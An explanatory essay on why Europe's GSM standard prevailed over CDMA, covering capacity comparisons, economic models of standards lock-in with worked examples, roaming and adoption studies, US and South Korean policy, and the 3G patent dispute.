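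Dupuis believes that without hopping, CDMA would "soon" have superseded GSM. He had fought for hopping, so he had reason to stress its importance. The technical part of his argument is sound, because GSM would still have needed widely spaced frequencies without hopping. It is less certain that CDMA would then have replaced GSM, since operators could also have added capacity by building more base stations.

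The other large improvement was adaptive multi-rate speech coding, or AMR. GSM's original speech coder used fixed numbers of bits for speech and error correction. With AMR, the network can change the balance during a call. When interference is high, it uses fewer bits for speech and more for error correction to keep the call usable. When the connection is good, the network can fit two calls into one slot.

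Gawora's chart appears to show 34 to 53 users in 5 MHz for GSM with AMR, compared with 21 to 23 without it. That is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as many, though some of the increase probably comes from closer frequency reuse. On these figures, IS-95's advantage shrinks to between nothing and a factor of two.

GSM needed more hardware to match CDMA's capacity. According to teaching slides from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, a small cell of the later WCDMA system could carry up to 86 calls per sector in 5 MHz with one transceiver. GSM could carry as many by using frequency hopping, AMR and the same frequencies in every cell, but it would need about 11 transceivers per sector. The textbook also says that narrowband systems in general can probably achieve many of CDMA's advantages, but with more complex engineering.

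### What capacity leaves out

CDMA was also late. In May 1992 Qualcomm expected to have car phones ready that summer and network equipment by the middle of 1993. Jacobs had predicted in January that commercial service was 12 months away, and Hardy calculates that he was off by about 40 months. Jacobs blamed the delay partly on the American industry's decision to adopt CDMA as a formal standard, which took until mid-1993. He also pointed out that CDMA had taken seven years to go from concept to commercial use, compared with 11 for GSM, so it may well have been the faster project, though it started later.

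The first CDMA base stations cost about $300,000 each, compared with $80,000 for TDMA. Each CDMA station would have had to carry almost four times as many calls to match TDMA's equipment cost per call, but IS-95 probably offered only two to three times the capacity of GSM. Jacobs expected the price to fall with mass production. However, many operators were building new networks that would have few customers for years. They mainly needed to cover a large area cheaply and had little use for extra capacity.

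Handsets were expected to cost about the same for both systems, but CDMA phones were scarce at first. Gregson reported that a new network in Seoul had 5,000 subscribers but could not get enough phones for another 20,000 people who wanted the service. Call quality was also mixed. Qualcomm said that CDMA virtually eliminated dropped calls because a phone can stay connected to two base stations while moving between cells. But a manager at Hutchison, which ran both kinds of network in Hong Kong, told Hardy that its CDMA system dropped as many calls as its much larger GSM system.

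The effect on battery life is harder to judge. Power control lets a CDMA phone transmit only as strongly as it needs to at each moment, and it transmits less when its user is silent. But a GSM phone can use a more efficient amplifier because its signal has constant strength, while a CDMA phone's amplifier must handle peaks in the signal. The trade association advertised longer talk time for CDMA but gave no supporting measurements.

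CDMA had no clear advantage in data service at first. The original IS-95 could send up to 14,400 bits per second, and GSM offered 9,600 or 14,400. A later version of IS-95 raised the limit to 115,000.

### Was GSM inferior?

GSM was not inferior to CDMA when Europe chose it in 1987. The CDMA systems of the time could not deliver what the operators needed, and Qualcomm had not presented its own system. Even in 1992, Qualcomm based its capacity claims on calculations and a trial with 70 phones.

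By the late 1990s, IS-95, a later system than GSM, could probably carry two to three times as many calls as basic GSM in the same spectrum. That was a substantial advantage where spectrum was scarce, but it was far smaller than Qualcomm's early claims, and AMR later removed much of it. The technical case that Europe made an avoidable error by staying with GSM is therefore weak. When the gap was widest, CDMA equipment was expensive and unproven, and by the time it had matured, GSM had improved too.

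The case against GSM is strongest for mobile data, which its designers had considered but underestimated. Reserved time slots suit phone calls, which need a steady stream of bits. Internet traffic comes in bursts, and a CDMA system automatically benefits when some users stop transmitting. Ericsson's *Wideband CDMA*, a history from the GSM side, says that CDMA2000 promised better data transfer than GSM. Europe also turned to CDMA techniques for 3G.

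The GSM design was better for some other purposes. When the European postal and telecommunications body CEPT compared radio systems for professional users, it found that in most situations CDMA was at least as efficient as GSM-R, the railway version of GSM. But GSM-R was significantly more efficient for emergency services, which often need to reach many people in a single group call.

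## Economic models of an early choice becoming permanent

GSM was a reasonable choice in 1987, but a reasonable early choice can keep out a better standard that arrives later. Economists have used small mathematical models to study how this happens. The models leave out most of what happened in mobile phones, so they can't prove that Europe was stuck with GSM. But they make the conditions for lock-in explicit, so readers can check whether a real case meets them.

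### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied two technologies that compete for users, where each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), illustrates this with an island where everyone gets a first car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers have no preference, but once more of them happen to use one side, the others join them. Something as small as a dog running into the road may have determined which side they all use.

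Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, use a simple form of the model. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses standard A or standard B for good. A buyer gets 1 from the standard they prefer and 0 from the other. They also get w for each person who already uses the standard they choose, so w measures the strength of the network effect. If A has a users and B has b users, a buyer who prefers B compares

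1 + wb (from choosing B) with wa (from choosing A)

and chooses A if a − b is greater than 1/w. Once A's lead passes 1/w, even the buyers who prefer B choose A. The lead can then only grow, and B never gets another user. Nobody has made a mistake, since each buyer took the better option available at the time. But no buyer had any reason to consider how the choice would affect those who came later.

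### A worked example

Suppose that w is 0.105. Then 1/w is about 9.5, so a standard locks in once its lead reaches 10 buyers. Suppose also that 60% of buyers prefer one standard, which Cabral and Kretschmer would call the better one. Until lock-in, each new buyer raises the better standard's lead by one with probability 0.6 and lowers it by one with probability 0.4. The process ends when that lead reaches +10 or −10.

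Let u(x) be the probability that the better standard eventually wins when its lead is x. The next buyer moves the lead to x + 1 or x − 1, so

u(x) = 0.6 u(x + 1) + 0.4 u(x − 1)

which rearranges to

u(x + 1) − u(x) = ⅔ [u(x) − u(x − 1)]

Each step up therefore adds two-thirds as much probability as the step before it. The probability is 0 at −10 and 1 at +10, and adding up the steps in between gives

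u(x) = [1 − (⅔)^(x + 10)] / [1 − (⅔)^20]

This is a case of the "gambler's ruin" formula. The technical note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general form. From an even start, x is 0 and the better standard wins 98.3% of the time. If a mandate makes the first few buyers take the worse standard, x starts negative.

| Early adoptions of the worse standard that a mandate forces | Chance that the worse standard wins |
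|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 10 | 100% |

Each further forced adoption of the worse standard multiplies the risk that it wins by about 1.5. A correct mandate lowers the risk by much less than a wrong one raises it, because the better standard was likely to win anyway. Forcing five early adoptions of the better standard cuts the risk from 1.7% to 0.2%. A government that picked a standard at random and forced five adoptions of it would end up with the worse standard 6.7% of the time, about four times as often as if it had done nothing. It would have to pick correctly at least 88% of the time to improve on doing nothing.

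These figures depend heavily on w. If the network effect were half as strong, a standard would need a lead of 20 to lock in, and five forced adoptions of the worse one would give it only a 0.2% chance of winning. If the effect were twice as strong, a lead of five would be enough, so five forced adoptions would lock in the worse standard immediately. Because phone networks interconnect, w is probably small for callers. It may be larger for operators, who gain from cheaper equipment and roaming.

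The example also shows that locking in the worse standard need not do great harm, because in this model having a common standard soon matters far more than having the better one. After lock-in, 40% of buyers get the standard they prefer instead of 60%, an average loss of 0.2 per buyer. By comparison, someone who joins a network of 50 users gets 5.25 from the network itself.

CDMA's position was different because it arrived after Europe had committed to GSM. Arthur thought this kind of case was the most common in practice. People adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and related equipment have adapted to it. By the same arithmetic, if 100 people already use the old standard, its network is worth 10.5 to the next buyer, so a new standard with no users must be better by more than 10.5 to attract anyone. A large enough improvement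 still wins, but the required size grows with every user the old standard gains.

### When lock-in fails

Arthur simplified the model by assuming that buyers cannot wait, that their benefit depends only on earlier adoptions, and that nobody owns either technology or can cut its price to promote it. He expected that letting the benefit also depend on later adoptions would often make lock-in more likely. Buyers who expect one standard to win would then choose it for that reason, and their choices can make the expectation come true even if it had little basis.

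The assumption that benefits keep growing matters more. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the gains from adoption level off. If only the first eight users of a standard add to its value in the worked example, the network can never be worth more than 0.84, less than the 1 that buyers get from their preferred standard. Buyers who prefer the smaller standard will keep choosing it, however far behind it falls. An operator that already has plenty of roaming partners and several competing equipment suppliers may be in this position.

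### When a government should step in

Cabral and Kretschmer added a government to the model. The government knows that one of the two standards is better but not which, and before anyone has bought either, both are equally likely to be. It can intervene once, by making a number of buyers adopt a standard of its choice. This could mean a subsidy, a regulation or the government's own purchases. The best policy depends on how much weight the government gives to future buyers compared with current ones.

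An impatient government, which cares almost only about current users, should back the standard that is ahead. Suppose A has 20 users, B has 12, and each user gains 0.105 when another person joins their network. One more user of A is then worth 20 × 0.105, or 2.1, to its existing users, while one more user of B is worth 1.26.

A patient government should do the opposite and support the standard that is behind, forcing enough adoptions to halve the lead. If A leads by eight, the government should force four adoptions of B. With the preferences in the worked example, a standard that leads by eight has a 96% chance of being the better one. If A is better, it will almost certainly win despite the handicap, and if it is worse, the handicap gives B time to recover. Without intervention, the market settles on the worse standard 1.7% of the time, and forcing four adoptions of B reduces this to 0.6%.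 Forcing eight would bring the risk back to 1.7%, because it would erase the whole lead and the information that buyers' choices had provided.

If a patient government can act only once, it should also wait until just before lock-in, when it has the most information. In the example, acting when one standard leads by two reduces the risk of a wrong outcome only from 1.7% to 1.6%, while acting at a lead of nine reduces it to 0.5%. This result is the hardest to apply because the government would have to know exactly what lead causes lock-in. If it waited one buyer too long, a small intervention could no longer change the outcome.

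How patient a government should be depends largely on how long people will use the technology. The benefit of a common network today goes to people who have already bought, whereas choosing the wrong standard harms everyone who buys later. If the wrong standard leaves each later buyer worse off by 0.2, the total loss is 10 with 50 later buyers and 1,000 with 5,000. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television in the 1950s, which had no likely substitute and would clearly last, with digital audio tape, which other recording devices were likely to replace soon. A government should have been patient about the first and could reasonably have concentrated on current users of the second. For lifespans in between, they think the best policy may be to favour neither standard.

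They use second-generation mobile phones as an example and conclude that either Europe or the United States chose wrongly, or that the two had different time horizons or weighted early users differently. A single generation of mobile technology is closer to audio tape than to colour television, which favours Europe's approach. But Europe acted before anyone had bought a digital phone, so the model's government would have learned nothing from buyers by then. European officials relied instead on the Paris trials, a source of information the model leaves out.

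Nuclear power is a closer match for forced early adoption. By the late 1950s there were about a dozen reactor designs and no clear favourite. The US Navy chose the light-water design for its submarines, which gave that design a decisive lead when a civilian market emerged. Cabral and Kretschmer cite the economist Robin Cowan's judgement that it was inferior to other designs. Puffert reports Cowan's claim more cautiously, as an argument that other designs might have been better with as much development. That is difficult to test because nobody developed them to the same degree.

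### Why firms may improve a shared standard more slowly

In Arthur's model, the standards change only if more people adopt them. *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) examines how a common standard affects research. Two firms start with an old technology, and each can try to develop a better one. If they share a standard, both benefit from any improvement, whichever firm paid for it, so each is tempted to leave the research to the other.

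In each period, a firm chooses its probability of success, ρ, and pays ½ρ² for it, so that raising ρ slightly costs ρ per unit. Let G be the total amount each firm gains when the shared standard improves, and let δ be the discount factor, the present value of 1 received in the next period. Under a shared standard, a firm's own success matters only if its rival fails, which happens with probability 1 − ρ when both choose the same ρ. Each firm invests until the cost of a little more effort equals the benefit:

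ρ = δ(1 − ρ)G, which gives ρ = δG / (1 + δG)

Now suppose that the firms keep separate standards for one more period. If only one succeeds, they will then agree to use its technology, but the successful firm can bargain for more than half of the value. Call its extra share h, which the other firm loses. A firm that succeeds while its rival fails now gains G + h. If the rival succeeds too, the firm's own success is still worth h, because it avoids bargaining from behind. The condition becomes

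ρ = δ[(1 − ρ)(G + h) + ρh], which gives ρ = δ(G + h) / (1 + δG)

This is larger than before whenever h is positive. With illustrative values of δ = 0.9, G = 0.5 and h = 0.1, each firm chooses a 31% chance of success under a shared standard and 37% under separate ones. The chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from 52% to 61%.

Faster progress alone doesn't make separate standards worthwhile, because the firms lose the benefits of a common standard in the meantime. With these numbers, the extra research is worth about 0.016 to each firm, while the new technology would add about 0.24 to each firm's profit in every period. Separate standards are therefore worthwhile only if lacking a common one costs each firm less than about 7% of that 0.24 per period. A much larger h would not help either, because each firm would spend too much trying to get ahead of the other.

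The result rests on four assumptions:

- Agreeing on a standard is irreversible, and the firms share all later improvements to it.
- The two firms together earn more in any given period with a common standard than without one.
- A better technology raises profits, and a firm that is ahead earns more than one that is behind.
- The firms bargain without cost and split the gains from an agreement equally.

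Cabral and Salant treat the irreversibility of adopting a common standard as crucial. If a firm could leave the standard whenever it invented something better, it could keep the advantage for itself and would have more reason to do the research. They conclude that separate standards are better for society as well as for the firms only if the cost to consumers is small.

The assumption that gains are fully shared is too strong for GSM, because patents let an inventor keep part of the gain. The standard also improved considerably under common ownership of the specification, for example through adaptive speech coding. Rivalry with CDMA may have encouraged this. That would fit the model, because two standards were competing worldwide even though Europe had only one. The free-rider problem was probably real but weaker than in the model.

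### Trying several technologies first

A government may also want to delay a standard to find out which technology is best. The economist Jay Pil Choi modelled this in *Standardization and experimentation* (1996). According to Cabral and Salant, Choi weighs the immediate benefits of a common standard against the long-term benefits of trying different technologies, and finds that under certain conditions it is better to try them first and standardise later. Firms in his model gain no advantage over each other by backing different technologies, so the delay is valuable mainly because it resolves uncertainty.

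A simple calculation, not taken from Choi, shows the logic. Suppose two technologies each have an even chance of being worth 10 a year or 4 a year. Choosing one untested gives 7 a year on average. Trying both and keeping the better one gives 10 three times out of four, or 8.5 on average. The trial is worthwhile if the extra 1.5 a year, over the life of the technology, exceeds the cost of having no common standard during the trial and of moving the losing technology's users afterwards.

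Europe tested systems in Paris before it chose GSM, but longer trials would not have shown how well Qualcomm's later system worked. Choi's argument supports waiting when the merits of existing candidates are uncertain, but it gives less support for waiting in the hope that someone will invent another one.

### The sceptics

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects but doubt that those effects are often harmful. They distinguish three degrees of what economists call path dependence, the influence of past choices on present outcomes. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, as with the side of the road people drive on. In the second, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but only later. In the third, the choice was an avoidable error. They find no convincing example of a market in which an avoidable error persisted.

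Their main theoretical criticism is of another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers have the same preferences. The first ten users of technology A get 10 each, the next ten get 11, and so on. The first ten users of technology B get 4 each, and the amount rises by 3 with every further ten users. The first buyer chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and every later buyer does the same. Yet 100 users would get 1,750 in total from B and only 1,450 from A.

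Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone who knew these figures could make money by changing the outcome. The owner of B could pay early users to join and recover the cost from later ones. The owner of A could try the same, but would have less to spend because A creates less value. (They put B's total at 2,090, apparently because they counted ten users too many, which doesn't affect the argument.) If nobody knows the figures, choosing A is bad luck, not an avoidable error. Arthur's result therefore requires buyers who see only their own immediate payoff. For the result to be an avoidable error, someone must also know better and fail to profit from it.

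Video recorders give them a real example of a late entrant that won. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived there in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time, twice as much as Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. Puffert cites other research showing that suppliers backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Network effects therefore influenced the outcome, but they did not protect the earlier format.

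Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about ownership applies less well to a mandate, because a mandate can block the deals that would otherwise correct a bad choice. Qualcomm promoted CDMA heavily, as they would expect of an owner, but it could not have paid a European operator to run CDMA in the bands reserved for GSM.

### What remains of the keyboard story

The sceptics have had more success with the QWERTY keyboard. Its reputation for inefficiency comes largely from tests by the US Navy, where August Dvorak, who invented the rival layout, was a commander and efficiency expert. Production reportedly rose 74% after some training (Library of Congress, 2023). The US government's purchasing agency announced its own experiment in January 1956 and decided a few months later to stay with QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that there is virtually no evidence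 that QWERTY is inferior.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, uses their own sources to argue against them. The ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak a 2 to 6% advantage, and Kay argues that even this would normally be enough to win in a competitive market, unless something such as the cost of retraining prevented it. He also calculates that QWERTY was about as good a solution to jamming keys as its designers could have found in 1873.

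Both sides can be right about the keyboard. People may still use QWERTY because of a problem that typewriters had in 1873, and replacing it may still cost more than it would bring. Paul David, who made the keyboard famous among economists, writes in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) that inefficiency was not his main interest. For him, path dependence means only that a process cannot shake off its own history, and whether the market has failed is a separate question.

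Britain's coal railways offer a stronger reply to the sceptics. They used small, old-fashioned wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. Regulations also required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners. The problem was solved soon after the government nationalised both industries. Puffert hesitates to call this an avoidable error, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules earlier. The loss is still much larger than any shown for the keyboard, and rules that protected existing owners helped to cause it.

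### What must be true for each model to apply

| Argument | Conditions that a real case must meet |
|---|---|
| Arthur: a lead becomes permanent | The value of a standard keeps rising with its number of users. Adopters choose separately and cannot wait or coordinate. No owner can pay people to switch. |
| Cabral and Kretschmer: back the laggard and wait | Arthur's conditions hold. Nobody knows which standard is better, but adoption gives some evidence. The technology will last a long time. The government can tell how close lock-in is. |
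| Cabral and Salant: a shared standard slows improvement | Firms share the gains from improvements and cannot leave the standard. With separate standards, a firm that gets ahead gains an advantage. Doing without a common standard costs little for a while. |
| Choi: experiment before choosing | Several candidates exist, and trials can show which is best. The later benefit of a better choice exceeds the cost of delay. |
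| Liebowitz and Margolis: an avoidable error | Someone knew, or could have found out, that another option was better. Its benefits exceeded all the costs of switching, including the cost of organising the switch. People still did not take it. |

Europe's choice of GSM did not meet Arthur's conditions, because the operators committed to it together instead of choosing one by one and following a chance lead. His model fits the following years better, when each additional operator had to decide whether to join a large and growing group. Even then, two of its conditions are doubtful, because operators had an organisation through which they could have coordinated a change, and the benefit of one more GSM network may have become small once there were many.

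## Roaming, adoption and the survival of CDMA

GSM had more than a million users in Europe by the end of 1993, according to Gandal and colleagues. Within ten years it had a billion users worldwide, although Europe's directive did not apply outside Europe. The table takes its 1993 figure from Gandal and colleagues and its 2002 figure from *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014). The other figures come from the operators' trade association, as quoted in *Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition* (Friesenbichler, 2013).

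| Date | GSM subscribers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | More than 1 million | Europe |
| 1995 | 10 million | Worldwide |
| 2002 | 809 million | 174 countries and regions |
| 2003 | More than 1 billion | Worldwide |
| 2010 | More than 5 billion, including users of later technologies in the GSM family | 212 countries |

In 2002 GSM had 75% of the world's 2G subscribers. CDMA had 114 million, or about 11%, and PDC, a standard used only in Japan, had 56 million.

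### A promised market

GSM had hardly any users in the early 1990s, but an operator outside Europe could judge it by Europe's commitments. Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion of global industry standards*, argue that when a large country or region chooses a single standard, the forecast number of users rises immediately, which leads other countries to adopt it. Funk (2002), in *Market and Committee Mechanisms in Setting Global Standards*, adds that committees mostly selected the mobile standards, while increasing returns to scale in the market made some of them global.

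The analogue generation fits this account. The American standard, AMPS, had a guaranteed home market in the United States, and operators in 80 countries had adopted it by the end of 1993. The Nordic standard, NMT, started in four small countries and spread to 36 countries.

Japan's large home market was not enough to spread its PDC standard abroad. The Japanese government made PDC the national standard in 1991, held seminars for Asian operators and advertised that it used spectrum more efficiently than GSM, but no foreign operator adopted it. Funk and Methe also consider how open a standard is, and this may explain the difference from GSM, since PDC belonged to the Japanese operator NTT. GSM also had a four-year head start.

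That head start also affected plans for a world standard. *Standards Competition in Wireless* (Sung, 1997) reports that the International Telecommunication Union set up a group in 1985 to agree on a common digital system. The group found that the European work was already too far advanced and turned to the next generation.

### Roaming, scale and early licences

When a German subscriber switches on a phone in Italy, the phone sends the identity on its SIM card to an Italian network. That network checks the identity with the German operator and later charges that operator for the calls. Roaming requires a radio link that both the phone and the network can use, and an agreement between the two operators. Each country that adopted GSM therefore gave every earlier adopter another possible roaming partner. Thirteen countries can form 78 pairs, and 174 countries can form 15,051.

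The number of pairs exaggerates the benefit, because most people travel to only a few countries. Roaming was most valuable in Europe, where nearly every country borders several others. Sung notes that international standards mattered less to Americans, who can travel thousands of kilometres without crossing a border. A shared standard also did not guarantee that a phone would work abroad. American GSM networks used frequencies near 2 GHz, so a phone made only for Europe's 900 MHz band did not work there, although its owner could put the SIM card into a local GSM phone.

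Scale makes equipment cheaper and more varied, which helps an operator even if its subscribers never leave the country. This was probably the main attraction of GSM for operators far from Europe. AMPS had already spread to 80 countries in the same way, when roaming between most of them cannot have mattered much.

GSM caused only part of the fall in phone prices, however. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, cite a fall in the price of a phone from $3,000 in the early 1980s to $200 ten years later, before GSM had many users. The gains from scale also went mainly to companies that had helped create the standard. Marukawa reports that Japanese manufacturers trying to sell GSM phones had to pay licence fees of 6–10% of the phone's price.

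Governments also gave European operators an early start by releasing spectrum. Germany had awarded a GSM licence to a second operator by 1989. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allocated no new spectrum for mobile phones between the early 1980s and 1994. It then set aside 120 MHz for personal communications services (PCS) and held its first auction of broadband PCS licences from December 1994 to March 1995. By that time every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator. Further American auctions ran until January 1997.

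A government can release spectrum early without choosing a standard. The FCC could have held its auctions in 1990 and still let the winners choose their own technology. Gruber and Verboven found that issuing a country's first mobile licence late had lasting effects. Mobile adoption grew faster in countries that started late, but they caught up so slowly that the estimated date of convergence ranged from 2002 to 2019, depending on the version of the model.

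The three influences are difficult to measure separately because Europe reserved the spectrum, agreed on the standard and planned for roaming at the same time. Early licensing probably explains much of Europe's lead over the United States in the mid-1990s. Roaming made the common standard more valuable within Europe, but scale better explains why operators on other continents adopted it.

### Why callers did not need a common standard

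Gandal and colleagues argue that interconnection can substitute for a shared standard. If everyone else in a town switches from CDMA to GSM, the one remaining CDMA customer can still call them all. The network effect for calls therefore depends on how many people have a phone of either kind, and gives the larger standard no advantage.

The larger standard's advantage in coverage may not last, though its advantage in equipment does. If CDMA works only in cities and GSM works everywhere, a CDMA customer loses service in the countryside unless the phone can also use another kind of network. This disadvantage shrinks as the CDMA network grows and disappears once both networks cover the same area.

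On this argument, a mobile market should tip completely to one standard only if that standard gets far ahead before its rival is established. Gandal and colleagues point to CDMA, which succeeded even though GSM had started first. Gruber and Verboven likewise observed that no system had taken the whole market in any country that allowed competing systems.

Customers who switched standards usually had to buy a new phone. Manufacturers could build phones that worked with two systems, but Marukawa reports that the early ones were heavier, cost more and had shorter battery life. The need for a new phone made it harder for operators to win each other's customers, but most customers in the 1990s were new, and it did not stop them from choosing the smaller standard.

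### Did a single standard speed up adoption?

Gruber and Verboven compared 140 countries, with 94% of the world's population, from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that the number of users follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and levelling off as the market fills. If y is the number of users and y* the number of people who might eventually become users, the curve is

log[y / (y* − y)] = a + bt

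Here t is time in years, a is how advanced the country is at the start and b is its speed of growth. They then estimated how b changed when a country introduced competing operators or competing standards.

Of the 118 countries with analogue networks, 13 had more than one standard. In the more detailed versions of the model, competing analogue standards lowered b by 0.06 to 0.07. The effect builds up over time. If a country with one standard reached 10% of its potential users after five years, an otherwise identical country with competing standards would have reached about 7%. But the effect disappears in one of the basic versions, which lets initial differences between countries persist.

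For digital service, the estimates were also negative but too imprecise to support a conclusion. A typical one was −0.13, with a margin of error from about −0.43 to +0.17. Only eight of the 87 countries with digital networks had competing standards, and most of those networks were only a few years old. Competition between operators had a much clearer effect, raising b by 0.12 to 0.18 in the basic versions. The number of companies may therefore have mattered more to the spread of digital phones than the number of standards.

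*Entry, Standards and Competition* (Koski and Kretschmer, 2005) uses three more years of data but studies fewer countries. It covers 32 industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000, though gaps in the data reduced the main analyses to 25. It examines when each country launched 2G service, the monthly cost of 120 minutes of peak-time calls, and how quickly the number of users grew.

Countries with a single mandated standard launched earlier. Among countries that had not yet launched, those with such a standard were between 4 and 27 times as likely to launch in any given year as similar countries without one, depending on the version of Koski and Kretschmer's model. The model did not account for when each government released spectrum, so part of the apparent effect of standards may be due to Europe's early licences and America's late auctions.

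The result for growth depends on a statistical adjustment. Countries that launched early were probably those where digital service promised the most profit, so comparing only the countries that had launched can be misleading. Koski and Kretschmer estimated each country's probability of having launched and used it to adjust their growth and price results. The effect of a single standard on growth was positive and statistically significant with this adjustment, but not significant without it.

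The adjusted estimate is far too large to take literally, since it would multiply the ratio of users to non-users by more than 100,000. The model includes a separate term for each country, and few countries changed their standards policy during the decade, so it probably could not separate the policy's effect from other lasting differences between countries. The study is therefore better evidence that a single standard helped than of how much it helped. Nokia, a leading GSM manufacturer, paid for part of the research.

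Prices were higher in countries with a single standard. Koski and Kretschmer attribute this to switching costs. Where standards compete, it is expensive to win over a customer who has already bought a phone for a rival system, so operators cut prices early to attract new customers. Under a common standard, an operator has less to lose by waiting. Koski and Kretschmer could not say whether faster adoption was worth the higher prices.

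The United States is especially hard to compare with Europe. Americans paid to receive mobile calls as well as to make them, and among the other countries in the study, only Canada and, until 1999, Mexico had the same rule. Koski and Kretschmer found signs that charging for incoming calls slowed adoption, but with only three such countries, they could not separate its effect from that of the countries' other differences.

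Both studies also compare one standard with several, not GSM with CDMA. A country that required every operator to use CDMA would count as having a single standard. Because the studies measure how many people bought phones, they leave out any later improvements that competition between standards may have produced.

### Free choice in the United States

CDMA survived in the United States because the rules let operators choose it. The FCC's PCS rules of September 1993 defined the new services broadly enough to include almost any mobile radio system and let auction winners choose their own standard. Companies that already ran analogue networks could also convert their spectrum, and began doing so in 1995.

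The delay in auctioning spectrum held back American mobile service but probably helped CDMA. The first auction ended in March 1995, about nine months before Qualcomm expected to bring its first products to market, so the winners were choosing equipment just as CDMA was becoming available. If the FCC had released the spectrum in 1990, most of them would probably have had to choose a TDMA system.

By 2003, CDMA, GSM and the American TDMA system had nearly equal coverage across the United States, according to Gandal and colleagues. No regulator had required operators to provide this coverage or to offer nationwide roaming. American customers got nationwide service without waiting for one standard to win, but they got it several years after Europeans had cross-border service.

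Gruber and Verboven cite the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who similarly thought that competition between systems in the United States may have slowed the spread of the existing technology but gave CDMA a chance to develop.

### South Korea's mandate

South Korea chose CDMA by government decision. In 1989 its communications ministry gave a state research institute, ETRI, $55 million to develop a digital mobile system, according to the trade magazine Voice&Data. ETRI first planned to use TDMA. *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, ETRI's own history of the project, explains that TDMA was already close to commercial use in Europe and North America, so adopting it would again make Korean companies depend on foreign technology. CDMA promised more capacity, and no foreign manufacturer was far ahead in building it.

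Many Korean companies preferred GSM, and academics and manufacturers worried that nobody had yet used CDMA in a commercial network. ETRI still signed a development agreement with Qualcomm on 6 May 1991. Voice&Data attributes the decision mainly to Qualcomm's willingness to work with ETRI.

Qualcomm and ETRI fell out in July 1993 over the exchanges that would connect the calls. Qualcomm wanted a new packet-switched design, while ETRI wanted to adapt an exchange it had already developed for Korea's fixed network. ETRI's *CDMA* (2015) describes how the institute went ahead without Qualcomm's data and combined the radio technology with its own exchange. The first call went through on 17 April 1994.

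The ministry responsible for commerce and industry had argued that Korea's second mobile operator should use TDMA. The communications ministry responded by moving the target date for commercial CDMA service forward two years, to 1995. ETRI dates the decision to make CDMA the national standard to May 1994, but Voice&Data dates it to 1993. The government then banned operators from using other digital systems, which was more restrictive than Europe's directive, which had not named a technology.

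Commercial CDMA service began in South Korea in 1996. ETRI calls it the first in the world, but Marukawa dates the first commercial CDMA launch to 1995. The start was slow. Phones that worked on both the CDMA and analogue networks cost $760 to $1,000, about twice as much as analogue ones, as RCR Wireless' *CDMA Receives a Cool Reception in South Korea* reported. Qualcomm was the only supplier of the chips, and a shortage of them delayed production.

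The government had also required operators to buy Korean-made equipment, according to RCR Wireless' *Shinsegi Telecomm Launches CDMA Network in South Korea* (1996). By the end of that year Korean companies had made all of the 1.02 million phones sold for the new system. In 2004 Samsung and LG together had 18.8% of the world mobile phone market, while no Japanese manufacturer had more than 2.3%. Korea and Japan had each started by choosing their own national standard, but American operators also used Korea's, so Korean factories could export the phones they made for customers at home.

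Korean operators could also decide how phones should handle the mobile internet. In *The Co-Evolution of Technology and Methods of Standard Setting*, Funk considers this an advantage Korea and Japan had over GSM countries. Western manufacturers failed to agree on common mobile internet standards in the late 1990s, so menus and content looked different from phone to phone. Because GSM operators everywhere used the same phones, they all had this problem at once.

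### A minority standard

In most of the world, GSM pre-empted CDMA rather than displacing it from markets where it was already in use. European operators had committed to GSM before CDMA existed as a product, and the directive then kept CDMA out of the reserved bands. In most other countries the choice was open, but CDMA usually lost to GSM, which was available about three years earlier and had a guaranteed market.

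CDMA attracted operators even after GSM had a large lead. KDDI, Japan's second-largest operator, adopted it in the late 1990s. CDMA had 114 million subscribers in 2002, enough to support several manufacturers and keep the technology improving. By then, European companies were building a form of CDMA into their next generation of networks.

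## Which parts of GSM were replaced and which lasted

European companies chose a form of CDMA for 3G because it used spectrum efficiently for both calls and data. The first 3G networks in Europe opened about ten years after the first GSM networks. Operators kept GSM's air interface running alongside the new one, and many still run it in 2026. For most parts of GSM, operators took a few years to add something better and much longer to remove the old version.

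### The dispute over 3G

*Wireless Infrastructure*, a book chapter on the politics of mobile networks, explains that Europe's choice of CDMA created a problem because Qualcomm owned the essential patents. Large suppliers had usually licensed their patents to each other for little or nothing while developing a standard. Qualcomm was too new and too small to compete with them in manufacturing, so it depended on its patents and insisted on royalties.

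European and Japanese suppliers responded with wideband CDMA (WCDMA), which combined code division with features of GSM. They said these features improved performance, but they also wanted new patents to bargain with. Qualcomm called the changes arbitrary and predicted, correctly, that they would make 3G slower and more complicated to introduce. It backed CDMA2000, which it developed directly from its 2G system. Phones made for one system did not work on the other.

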